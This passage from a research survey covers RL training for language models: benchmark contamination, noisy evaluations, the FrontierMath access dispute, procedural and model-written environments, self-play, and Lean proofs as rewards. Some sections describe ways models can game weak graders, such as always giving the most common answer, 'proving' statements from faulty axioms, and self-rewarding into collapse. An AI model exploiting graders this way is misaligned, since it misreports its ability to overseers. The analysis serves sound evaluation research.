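Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of the text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is strong evidence of contamination, because skill at maths isn't enough to recover the missing part of a question. The zeros on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, which came out after Qwen2.5, strengthen the case. With 80% of the text, even Llama completed three of the 30 AIME 2025 questions, so a model can sometimes guess a short ending.

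None of this shows that Qwen's developers trained on the tests deliberately. Public code repositories hold many benchmark problems with their solutions, and it is hard to remove every copy from a web-scale dataset. A model also doesn't necessarily memorise a benchmark that is older than it is. Minerva Math predates Qwen2.5, but Qwen2.5 shows almost no sign of having memorised it.

### Random rewards on fresh problems

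Contamination could explain why random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points in *Spurious Rewards*. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues repeated that experiment, they first found a simpler cause for part of the gain. The usual test wraps each question in a chat template, the fixed text that marks a user's turn. The untuned Qwen models had not learned this format, and it lowered their scores by roughly 20 to 28 points. A model could therefore gain about as much as *Spurious Rewards* reported just by learning the template.

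To separate recall from skill, the team wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems. Each combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, in 1 to 20 steps. Nobody could have memorised these problems, since they didn't exist when Qwen2.5 came out. The answers have many decimal places, so an exact match would almost never happen. The grader instead gives partial credit. If the model answers *x* and the right answer is *y*, the reward is

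$$r = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\min(|x-y|,\,1) - \tfrac{1}{2}\min\!\left(\frac{|x-y|}{|y|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the right answer is 200, an answer of 200.5 earns about 0.75, an answer of 210 earns about 0.48 and an answer of 500 earns nothing.

The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on another 300, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step ones. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most small gains, which mostly disappeared on the ten-step problems. Reversed rewards made performance collapse.

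Wu, Zhang and colleagues, like Shao and colleagues, attribute the difference to clipping. A model that has memorised an answer gives the words in it high probabilities, and clipping lets random updates raise them further. In the ten-step problems, a typical word had a probability of about 50%. With a limit of 20% of that probability, it can fall to 40% or rise to 60% before clipping applies, and random pushes in the two directions cancel out.

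This explains much of the gain on MATH-500, but random rewards may have failed on ten-step arithmetic because the model was bad at that less familiar kind of task, rather than because the problems were new. Wu, Wang and colleagues tested that possibility on the uncontaminated arithmetic puzzles from their one-example experiments. The models could often solve these puzzles within several tries. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 60.4% to 69.2%. Correct rewards raised them to 82.4% and 76.0%.

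Random rewards can therefore work without contamination. The two studies are compatible if random rewards strengthen whatever a model can already produce with some confidence, whether that is a general skill or a memorised answer. Qwen2.5 has both on MATH-500, so a gain there could come from strengthening either one.

### Gains that disappear on repeated testing

Even on a clean test, a reported gain may be due to chance. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample their answers. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points. The problem is worst on small tests such as the AIME, which has 30 questions a year, so one more right answer adds 3.3 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters also changed its AIME score by up to 8 points.

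They then retested published models under the same conditions, averaging ten runs on the AIME. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B** | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 |
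| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 |

Each model in bold is a starting point, and other teams produced the models below it by training it with RL. The Open-RS team reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Among the RL models based on the 1.5B distilled model, they judged only DeepScaleR's gains robust across benchmarks.

That verdict is a little too harsh for some of the others. STILL-3's 6-point gain on AIME 2024 has a standard error of about 2.3 points, based on the spread between runs, so it probably reflects more than random variation in the sampled answers. But on AIME 2025 the gain was only 1.7 points, well within the noise.

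RL brought significant gains in models that had not already been trained in long reasoning. Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH500. Recall of memorised problems could explain some of this gain, but the score on Minerva Math also rose, from 17.3% to 34.4%, and Qwen shows almost no sign of having memorised that test.

The AIME results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are more worrying. Two versions trained with RL, Oat-Zero and LIMR, gained 7 to 10 points on the 2024 questions and nothing on the 2025 ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this overfitting. Another possible explanation is that RL made the model better at recalling the 2024 answers, since in the memorisation tests it could complete a fifth of the 2024 questions and none of the 2025 ones. The 2025 exam was also harder, but not out of reach for a model of this size, since OpenThinker, a 7B model trained on worked reasoning,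 scored 26.0% on it.

The re-evaluation shows that a gain of a few points on 30 questions is weak evidence that a new dataset or grader helps, especially if the gain comes from a single run. It dates from April 2025 and covers small models, so it can't show that later and larger RL runs failed.

### Access to FrontierMath

The dispute over FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard maths problems, was about who had seen the test. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024, and OpenAI reported a record score on it for o3 the next month. Epoch AI didn't disclose that OpenAI had paid for the work until around the time of the o3 announcement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding.

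After criticism online, Epoch AI set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, but the contract hadn't stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more transparent with them.

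OpenAI denied having used the problems to guide o3's development. In a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI that the material wouldn't be used for training. Outsiders had no way to verify this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was accurate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before testing o3 on the held-out set.

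In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that even this test would be compromised, because OpenAI would still own and see the questions in the held-out set. The MATH500 experiment with unanswered test questions suggests he had a point, since a model can improve from questions alone. But that works only if the model's most common answer is often right, and models in early 2025 solved few FrontierMath problems.

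Epoch AI later withheld more of FrontierMath from OpenAI. By the time it published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI could see all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the main part of the benchmark, but not the solutions to 53 of them. In Tier 4, a newer and harder set, Epoch AI withheld both the questions and the solutions for 20 of 48 problems, which meets Romer's objection for those 20.

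The split also allows a direct check for memorisation. The figures for GPT-5.2 Pro come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*:

| Model | Problems | Solved, OpenAI has solutions | Solved, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

If OpenAI had trained on the problems, its models should do better on those whose solutions it had. In Tier 4 they did worse on those problems, perhaps because the held-out ones happen to be easier. In Tiers 1–3 GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on them, but Epoch AI found neither of that model's differences statistically significant. So there is no good evidence of memorisation, but with only 53 held-out solutions, the standard error of the gap is about 7.5 points, and the comparison could easily miss a 10-point advantage.

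### What each safeguard costs

Keeping a test private protects it most directly, but it also means fewer people can find its mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Secrecy can't be the only cause of such errors, since SWE-bench Verified also had many faulty items for a long time, even though it is public and outsiders could inspect them.

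Private tests are also awkward to run, because the company hosting a model receives every test question. Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through another company for data security, as it explains in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. That service failed so often that Epoch AI tested the model on a random sample of 100 problems instead of all 290, which made the score less precise.

Questions written after a model's training cutoff don't need to be kept secret, so anyone can use them. But the next model may train on them, so someone has to keep writing new ones. Each batch may differ in difficulty, which makes it hard to compare scores from different years. A yearly exam like the AIME also has too few questions to detect small gains.

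A program can generate as many fresh problems as a tester wants at almost no cost. But the generator from Wu, Zhang and colleagues tests only long arithmetic, and problems that represent most valuable work are much harder to generate. If a developer trains on the generator's output, new problems from it are a held-out split from the same source, so a high score shows little beyond skill at that kind of problem.

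*About FrontierMath* describes Epoch AI's collection of unsolved problems in research mathematics whose solutions a program can check. Their answers can't leak because nobody has found them yet. But suitable problems are rare, and each one stops being a clean test once someone publishes a solution.

An owner that doesn't train models would avoid the conflict of interest in FrontierMath, where OpenAI owned the problems and also wanted a high score on them. The main obstacle is money. Epoch AI approached several possible funders before it partnered with OpenAI. An independent owner would need to pay experts to write problems that nobody could then sell as training data, and would still need to keep them from leaking during tests.

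Holding tasks back hurts researchers outside the labs most. Only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems are public. A large lab can commission its own training tasks, while a university group often depends on what others release. The most practical approach for such a group is probably to train on older public tasks and test on newer ones, with enough questions and repeated runs to tell a real gain from noise.

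## Tasks generated by programs and by language models

A group that can't buy tasks can generate its own. For some kinds of problem, a short program can produce as many tasks as needed and grade the answers reliably. A language model can write tasks for a much wider range of work, but someone has to make sure that the tasks and their graders are correct.

### How a procedural environment works

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) describe a procedural environment as a prompt template, a problem generator and a grader, with a whole number that sets the difficulty. In their sorting environment, the generator picks random numbers and the template asks the model to put them in ascending order. Raising the difficulty makes the list longer. The grader runs a sorting program on the same list and compares the result with the model's answer.

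Grading is easy here because the environment can run a program, which the model can't do. Sorting numbers doesn't require a language model, and Zeng and colleagues compare the exercise to teaching a child to multiply by hand when calculators exist. They hope the model will learn general habits, such as splitting a problem into parts and checking its own work.

A program can grade a Sudoku answer without solving the puzzle. The generator creates the puzzle by blanking out some of the cells in a completed grid, and the grader checks that every row, column and box in the answer contains each number once. This check stays quick even for a very large grid, while solving one can take impractically long. The grader also accepts any valid solution, which matters when the remaining numbers allow more than one. The same method works in calculus, where the generator picks a function, differentiates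 it and gives the model the result to integrate.

A difficulty setting is most useful if the harder problems build on the easier ones. For example, a model that can sort any 11 numbers can also sort any 10, because adding a number smaller than the other 10 doesn't change their order.

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 task generators with graders, covering algebra, geometry, logic, graphs and games. The tasks' difficulty is adjustable, and DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the code tasks was about 62 points lower on the hard settings than on the easy ones.

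They also tested whether raising the difficulty gradually helps. One copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to spell words backwards starting with three-letter words, and the words got longer whenever its performance passed 70% over 20 steps. Another copy trained on words of all lengths from the start. The first learned faster and ended up better, even on the longest words.

Training on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems raised scores unevenly on existing maths benchmarks. On MATH, the set of competition problems from which MATH-500 is drawn, Qwen's score rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, but Llama-3.2-3B's rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%. Both models gained 0.5 points on grade-school problems, well within the margin of error. Some of Qwen's gain on MATH may come from memorised problems.

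### Difficulty that rises with the model

Zeng and colleagues built 400 environments by hand, drawing on programming contests, mathematical operations, logic puzzles and classic algorithms. Their training method, RLVE, adjusts the difficulty of each environment separately. Every environment starts at level 0 and has no maximum level. Once the model has made enough attempts at the highest level so far, RLVE adds a harder level if the model's accuracy there is at least 90%. It then drops the easiest level if the range has become too wide.

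This rule moves the model to the next level while the current one is still somewhat useful for training. If every problem at a level had a pass rate of 90%, about 57% of groups of eight rollouts would still contain both successes and failures.

To test the rule, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on sorting and multiplication with fixed difficulty ranges. When the range was too easy, the share of effective tasks fell to zero and learning stopped. When the range was very wide, the model kept learning, but slowly, because few problems were at a suitable difficulty.

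A developer could try to choose a better difficulty range by hand, but this becomes impractical with many environments. After 400 steps of joint training on 256 environments, the highest difficulty level reached varied from 0 to 12 between environments. A fixed range of 0 to 20 covers all of these, but all four models the team tested did worse with it than with RLVE.

The main experiment started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, the same stalled model that NVIDIA later used for Golden Goose. These are the average gains on six benchmarks of maths, coding and logic:

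| Further training on | H100 GPU hours | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| RLVE's 400 environments | about 1,100 | 3.37 |
| The original 136,000 tasks | 3,600 | 0.49 |

RLVE therefore improved the model more than 20 times as much per GPU hour. Zeng and colleagues hadn't designed the environments to resemble the benchmarks, so the model must have learned something fairly general. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of adaptive difficulty from the effect of new tasks, which also helped this model in the Golden Goose experiment.

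In a second experiment, the team started from OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had not yet been trained with RL on reasoning. Training with RLVE led to an average score about 2 points higher than the same number of steps on DeepMath-103K, although the two did about equally well on the AIME. Zeng and colleagues also say their environments were far cheaper to build than DeepMath, but this is hard to judge because building RLVE mainly took experts' time.

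Hand-built generators also cover a narrow range of skills. They work well for problems with exact rules, but few people could write a program that generates realistic customer complaints or legal disputes and grades the responses. Even within academic subjects, RLVE barely improved the 1.5B model's performance in science.

### More kinds of problem or more problems

Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 of their 400 environments and generated 50 problems from each, for a test of 2,500 problems. They trained each of four models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the other environments. All four models were more accurate on the test when trained on larger collections.

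A single generator can produce unlimited problems, so the models trained on the small collections were short of different kinds of problem rather than problems overall. But the 50 test environments came from the same builders and similar sources, so the result shows that a model gets better at related puzzles, not that its skills transfer to all kinds of work.

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, tested variety while holding the number of problems fixed. A language model wrote 20,000 coding problems of one kind, in which the solver has to write a function from a description and examples. For comparison, it wrote 5,000 problems of that kind and 5,000 of each of three others:

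- predict what a function returns for a given input
- find an input that produces a given output
- find an input that makes a function fail a test.

When trained on four kinds of problem, Qwen3-8B did significantly better on maths benchmarks. On coding, it did slightly worse with one attempt but better with ten. By contrast, increasing the number of real programming-contest problems from 25,000 to 81,000 helped little. These results and Apple's on tool use are fairly strong evidence that developers should add new kinds of task before adding more of the same kind.

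### Building generators automatically

If variety matters this much, building environments by hand becomes the bottleneck. Zeng and colleagues tried using leading language models instead, but the models often wrote ambiguous prompts, unreliable generators and graders that couldn't handle varied answers. The models also had difficulty finding problems that are much easier to check than to solve.

*SCALER* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) made this easier by starting from programming-contest problems, which come with correct solutions. A language model writes only the generator, and a known solution provides the correct answers. For each generator, the pipeline runs several independent solutions on varied inputs and requires them to agree. It also generates many problems of the same size and checks that the answers vary enough, since a model could otherwise score well by always giving the most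 common answer. The pipeline produced 2,739 environments from 4,973 contest problems.

SCALER lowers the difficulty when accuracy falls below a target and raises it when accuracy is above. It also stops using an environment temporarily if the difficulty hasn't risen over the last ten steps. These are the average scores on five benchmarks after training on different material, in percent:

| Training material | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
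|---|---|---|
| None | 25.74 | 35.91 |
| 7,500 MATH problems | 38.89 | 52.04 |
| DeepMath-103K | 39.07 | 51.08 |
| RLVE | 37.80 | 53.52 |
| SCALER | 40.18 | 54.25 |

Most of the improvement came from doing any RL at all. Even the least effective material raised the scores by 12 to 15 points, and the best added only about 2 to 3 points more. On the smaller model, RLVE did worse than both fixed sets of maths problems, so generated environments aren't always the better choice.

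SCALER's lead on the smaller model also depends on how its rule for retiring environments is set. With two other settings, its average fell to 38.12 and 38.89, below DeepMath's 39.07. Its results still improved as the number of environments grew from 8 to 2,739, which supports the case for variety. SCALER also shows that much of the work of building environments can be automated when trusted solutions already exist.

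### Terminal tasks written by a model

Most practical work doesn't come with a generator or a set of trusted solutions. For terminal work, *SETA* had Claude Opus 4.6 write the whole task, including the instructions, files, solution and tests. To keep the tasks realistic, it started from human-written material, such as data-science notebooks and Stack Overflow questions with accepted answers.

One source was a question about turning text into a date in Java. In the resulting task, a program that reads an event log crashes because it can't parse the dates. Fixing the crash isn't enough, because the monthly report may still be wrong. Java numbers January as month 0, a detail explained in a related post that was also used as source material.

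For each task, SETA checks that every test fails before any work is done and passes after the model's own solution runs. These checks are similar to the usual ones for SWE-bench tasks, but they are weaker here because one agent wrote both the solution and the tests. If both rely on a report layout that the task doesn't specify, the agent's solution will pass while correct solutions with other layouts fail.

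To catch such cases, another agent examines tasks on which every attempt failed. It reads the tests, the instructions and the records of the attempts, then decides whether the task is hard or faulty. It rejected 94 tasks, or about 2%. The true share of faulty tasks is probably higher, because this agent doesn't examine tasks that the model sometimes solves. In Zhang and colleagues' study of SWE-Gym, faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved affected training most.

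The final collection has 4,567 tasks, of which 1,312 are variants of earlier ones. A model controls difficulty less precisely than a generator does. When the model tried to make a task easier, the share of tests that Qwen3-8B passed rose in 77% of cases. When it tried to make a task harder, the share fell in only 60% of cases.

SETA also gives partial credit:

$$r = \frac{\text{tests passed}}{\text{total tests}} + 0.2 \text{ if all tests pass}$$

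With partial credit, a rollout that passes six of eight tests earns 0.75, and one that passes all eight earns 1.2. This raised the share of tasks whose rollouts received different rewards from 49% to 86%. Partial credit also limits the damage from an impossible test, which would make every rollout fail under pass-or-fail grading. Instead, every rollout loses the same amount, which GRPO subtracts, and the other tests can still provide a useful signal.

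Training on 560 of the tasks raised Qwen3-8B's average score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 3.1% to 10.7% over eight evaluations. Such a substantial gain from so few tasks suggests that most of the model-written tests were good enough to learn from.

### Defects in model-written tests

Tests that a model has written but no one has run can be very unreliable. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the tests that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to repair weak graders rejected the reference fix, though newer models may do better. On a different benchmark that Rajan cites, only 9.21% of model-written test suites both accepted correct fixes and rejected wrong ones.

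Asking another model to review the tests doesn't solve the problem. A language-model judge concluded that certain tests would block a known wrong fix, and Rajan could check 61 of these verdicts by running the tests. About half of them (30) were wrong.

Running the tests catches most of these defects with little effort. SETA's check on its own solution would have rejected every test of the kind that makes up the 61.9%. But finding tests that are too lenient also requires examples of wrong solutions, and the only one in SETA's checks is the case where the agent does nothing.

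The instructions can be wrong too. In SWE-smith, a language model writes the description of each bug. Rajan compared agents' successful changes with the reference fixes and found 15 that followed the description more closely than the reference did. In those tasks, the description and the reference fix disagreed about what the program should do.

### Tool-use tasks

Tasks for agents that use business tools need a working copy of each tool as well as tests. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ENVFACTORY*, had language models build 85 such environments, with 842 tools for shopping, finance, travel, office work and similar uses. One agent looks for documentation of real services online, and another writes a database and the code for the tools. A third tests whether

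- the tools match their descriptions
- they run without errors
- they return the expected results
- they change the database correctly.

If a test fails, the third agent reports the likely cause and the second revises the code. This repeats until every test passes or the budget runs out.

To write a task, the pipeline first picks a sensible sequence of tools. For example, booking a hotel requires the hotel's identification number, which a customer wouldn't know, so the sequence must include a tool that lists hotels. A model then writes a request that requires those tools, and makes the request vaguer, like one from a real customer.

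The answer key also comes from a model. Agents attempt the request several times, and the pipeline selects the best attempt as the reference. During RL, the grader compares the model's tool calls and the final state of the database with this reference. Combining the two comparisons worked better than using either alone. But if the agent misunderstood a vague request in the selected attempt, the grader would reward the model for misunderstanding it the same way.

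The team first fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 1,622 example conversations and then used RL on 953 more. These are the average scores across four tool-use benchmarks:

| Model | Before | After fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 16.27 | 18.60 | 19.74 |
| 4B | 24.09 | 27.29 | 30.77 |
| 8B | 29.23 | 30.82 | 33.40 |

RL raised the two larger models' scores more than fine-tuning did. But RL without the fine-tuning was less reliable. It raised the 4B model's score on one benchmark from 33.50 to 41.38 but lowered the 8B model's score on another from 32.33 to 29.08.

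Xu, Wang and colleagues also compared training on 50, 75 and 85 environments. Scores on one benchmark improved each time, but less from 75 to 85 than from 50 to 75. They interpret this as diminishing returns and suggest that the later environments overlap with earlier ones. That is plausible, but we would expect a smaller gain anyway, because the second step added only 10 environments and the first added 25.

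A comparison with other collections is better evidence that the content of the environments matters more than their number. The 8B model scored 33.40 with these 85 environments, 32.72 with a rival collection of 191, and 28.65 with a third collection of 526.

### Making an existing environment harder

A developer can also make a task harder by keeping its goal and complicating its environment. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (Jing, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) did this with 294 tasks from three agent benchmarks. In one task, the agent reads customer, bank and invoice records from three files and has to reconcile them. In the harder versions, it first has to look up links, prepare an export, recover an index and deal with unfamiliar encodings. Each version builds on the one before, for up to ten rounds.

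To validate a new version, a program repeats the changes from the previous version and checks that it gets the same environment. It then works through the new steps in a fresh session to confirm that the agent can still reach all the original information. The goal and the grader stay the same, so a model doesn't have to write new tests that might be faulty. Three researchers reviewed 60 tasks before and after the changes and found no leaked answers, missing information or ways around the grader.

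The new environments were much harder. On one benchmark of 105 tasks, the success rate of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 82.86% to 5.71%. On the reconciliation task, the model made 171 tool calls, up from three, and ran out of turns before it had gathered all the records.

This difficulty may not be the most useful kind for training. When the team removed the added dependencies from 15 of the hardened tasks, the model solved all of them, so the added difficulty came from reaching the records rather than reconciling them. Real company systems can be just as awkward, but a model could also become good at getting around artificial obstacles it would rarely meet elsewhere.

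The procedure also continues until the model fails three attempts or another stopping condition is met. That suits a benchmark, but RL needs tasks that the model sometimes solves. The average success rate was 60% after one round and 17% after two, so a developer would probably want to stop after one or two rounds.

Jing and colleagues collected 8,428 of DeepSeek's attempts in the harder environments and fine-tuned three smaller models on them. Those models scored 7.00 to 14.61 points higher on the original benchmarks than models fine-tuned on attempts in ordinary environments, which means the harder environments produced better examples to imitate. Jing and colleagues didn't test the environments with RL, so it remains unclear whether they would supply good rewards.

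### Models that set their own problems

In self-play, a model writes the tasks it learns from. *Absolute Zero* (2025) introduced a version that needs no existing problems. The model proposes a coding task, such as predicting what a function will return for a given input. A program runs the code to check that the task is valid and to find the answer. The model then tries to solve the task. It receives one reward for correct solutions and another for proposing tasks that are challenging but learnable, as *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also describes.

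Running the code produces the answers in this setup, so the model can't corrupt them. It can still propose repetitive or pointless tasks, and it may run out of new ones. Sancaktar and colleagues interpret Absolute Zero's results as showing that training the model to write tasks added little over training it only to solve them. They think gains level off because the task-writer is too limited. Xu, Xiao and colleagues similarly argue that the task-writer's ability limits how difficult the tasks can be.

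Sancaktar and colleagues therefore used a stronger task-writer, GPT-OSS 120B, without training it. The model writes a problem based on a piece of real code, and a weaker setting of the same model attempts it 32 times. The task-writer then makes the problem harder or easier depending on how many attempts succeed, and the process repeats for six rounds. This produced about four times as many usable problems as asking for a separate problem each time. Adding 20,000 of them to 25,000 real contest problems improved coding scores for models with up to 32 billion weights.

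Training on the generated problems alone matched the overall coding score achieved by training on real ones. But most of the gain came on easy questions, and performance on medium ones fell. The filter kept every problem with a pass rate between 1% and 97%, and most of those were easy. Difficulty therefore needs as much attention in generated sets as in collected ones.

Jing and colleagues describe two newer systems. SPICE (2025) bases its problems on a large collection of documents, and SPADE (2026) trains an environment designer together with the model that learns in those environments. Using outside documents at least addresses the worry that a model will run out of new problems to write.

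Self-play is much riskier when the model also supplies the answers, for instance by treating its most frequent answer as correct. Gupta and Joshi report that this can help on small sets, but that in large-scale training, every self-generated reward in one study led to collapse by roughly 1,000 steps. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising as the model became more consistent, including in its mistakes.

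A little outside checking can prevent this. In one experiment in the same survey, a reward that required a Lean proof of the most common answer worked almost as well as real answer keys, with an average score of 35.40 compared with 35.56. In another, providing correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random.

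### Whether cheap tasks waste computing power

Generated tasks directly challenge the claim by Erdil and colleagues at Mechanize that cheap tasks waste the computing power a lab uses to train on them. An extra sorting problem costs almost nothing, yet the 1.5B model gained far more per GPU hour from RLVE than from its original tasks. The 400 environments took a lot of expert work, but that work is spread over an unlimited number of problems.

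Model-written environments can also be cheap. In the work on harder environments, the task-writer used about 89,000 tokens per accepted version on one benchmark, which would cost about $1.34 at the $15 per million tokens that Mechanize assumed. That figure excludes failed versions and the cost of testing each version, but it is a tiny fraction of what labs pay for a typical commissioned task.

Erdil and colleagues are right that a large supply of poor tasks is a bad use of computing power. Tripling the number of contest problems hardly helped Sancaktar and colleagues' model, and generated problems that were too easy made it worse at problems of medium difficulty. But expensive tasks can also be repetitive, badly matched to the model or wrongly graded, so a task's price is a poor guide to whether it has these faults.

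These experiments can't settle the question for the largest labs, because a useless task costs so little in them. SCALER used eight attempts per problem, each with at most 8,192 tokens, which would cost less than $1 even at $15 per million tokens. Mechanize estimated that a long agent task costs $480 per training run, which gives a developer a much stronger reason to pay for careful checking.

The models are also much smaller than the leading ones. The later study of Absolute Zero used models with 3 and 7 billion parameters because its computing power was limited, and Gupta and Joshi found that models trained in their field rarely exceed 32 billion. A leading model may already have the basic reasoning skills that puzzles teach. Longer lists or larger grids might then test its ability to carry out many repetitive steps more than its reasoning.

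SETA provides one of the few public tests on a stronger model. Training on its tasks raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 40% to 43%, but the new score has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so the gain could easily be noise.

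## Rewards for work that has no answer key

A program can check the result of a puzzle, a bug fix or a tool-use task, but it can't check most paid work. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, has more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations. According to Kourabi and Patel, one task is to file a tax return for an invented person, and another is to make slides as a client adviser for a resort. The tax return has a correct amount due, but nobody could list every good set of slides. OpenAI therefore asks experts to choose between the model's work and a human professional's. Expert comparison is practical for a test, but far too slow for training on the scale of R1-Zero, which used 5.3 million scored attempts.

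Many exam questions also lack a single numerical answer that a rule could check. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that only 60.3% of the maths problems in their exam data had one. Across a wide range of university subjects, the share was 45.4%.

A developer can make such questions checkable by adding answer options, but the options can also make the questions easier. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) removed the options from multiple-choice questions whose answers are expressions such as matrices or inequalities. The score of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, fell from 69.33% to 55.58%. In one example, the model had worked backwards from the options. The team also trained a 4B model on questions about the same subjects in three formats. Its average benchmark score rose from 13.31 to 25.15 with multiple-choice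 questions, 31.19 with numerical answers and 31.80 with full expressions. Training on multiple-choice questions improved the model, as it did in the Golden Goose experiment, but the model improved more when it had to produce the answer itself.

Developers have four main substitutes for an answer key: formal proofs, language models as judges, the model's confidence or the agreement among its own answers, and real-world outcomes.

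### Formal proofs

A research proof has no short answer to compare with a key. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions*, which presents a model's attempts at ten research-level problems, notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

Lean replaces the expert reader with a program. Someone writes the theorem in Lean's formal language, and the model writes a proof in the same language. Lean reduces the proof to very small steps, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and theorems already proved. The reward is 1 if the kernel accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. This requires no reference proof, so a model can earn the reward with a new argument.

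This reward is sound for the theorem as written, however long or strange the proof, but that theorem may not be the one its author intended. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examines five widely used Lean benchmarks for such mismatches. Some come from Lean's conventions, such as defining division by zero as zero and computing 2 − 3 as 0 in the natural numbers. A formula that looks right to a mathematician can therefore mean something else in Lean.

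Other mismatches are simple mistakes. One problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, involved the smallest period *N* of a sequence. The formal version assumed that no number below *N* is a period, but its definition made 0 a period of every sequence. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, so a model could prove anything from them.

The team's automatic checks produced 4,833 findings on 10,318 problems. These totals cover 13 overlapping versions of the five benchmarks, and one problem can trigger several findings, so they don't show how many problems are faulty. Most findings are only warnings, such as a division where the checker couldn't rule out a zero denominator. Only 398 come with a proof of the fault. Of these, 208 are in ProverBench, mostly because its files declare statements as axioms, which lets a model "prove" a statement by citing it. In FormalMath, the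 largest of the five benchmarks, the checks proved 141 faults in 5,560 problems, or about 2.5%.

The true share of faulty statements is probably higher, because these checks can't test whether a formal statement matches the original problem. A language model can help test this, but it raises many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct.

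A faulty statement can harm training in two ways. If the statement is false, every attempt fails and the model learns nothing from it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues repaired 20 statements that nobody could have proved, and two models that had solved none of the originals then solved three and two of the repaired versions, respectively. If the statement is too weak, the model earns the reward for solving an easier problem. For example, the AI system Aristotle solved a version of Problem 124, one of the questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, that was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the mistake until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

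The software around the kernel can also fail. Lean versions before 4.20.0 had a bug that let one command report success when the kernel had not checked a proof. The bug affected at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with RL.

Until recently, translating ordinary mathematics into Lean was slow work for specialists. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Meta claimed in a May 2026 paper to have formalised 26 textbooks, but the result was full of errors. In September, Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October 2026. The company had a Lean version the next day, according to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026). To trust a proof like this,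 an expert mainly has to check that the formal statement and its definitions match the conjecture, which is much less work than checking the whole argument.

None of these accounts describes Lean as a training reward. For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model wrote its Lean certificates after finding the arguments. OpenAI also credits the earlier disproof of a geometry conjecture to a general-purpose reasoning model rather than one trained specifically for mathematics. These results show that Lean can check very advanced work, but not that Lean checks taught the models to do it.

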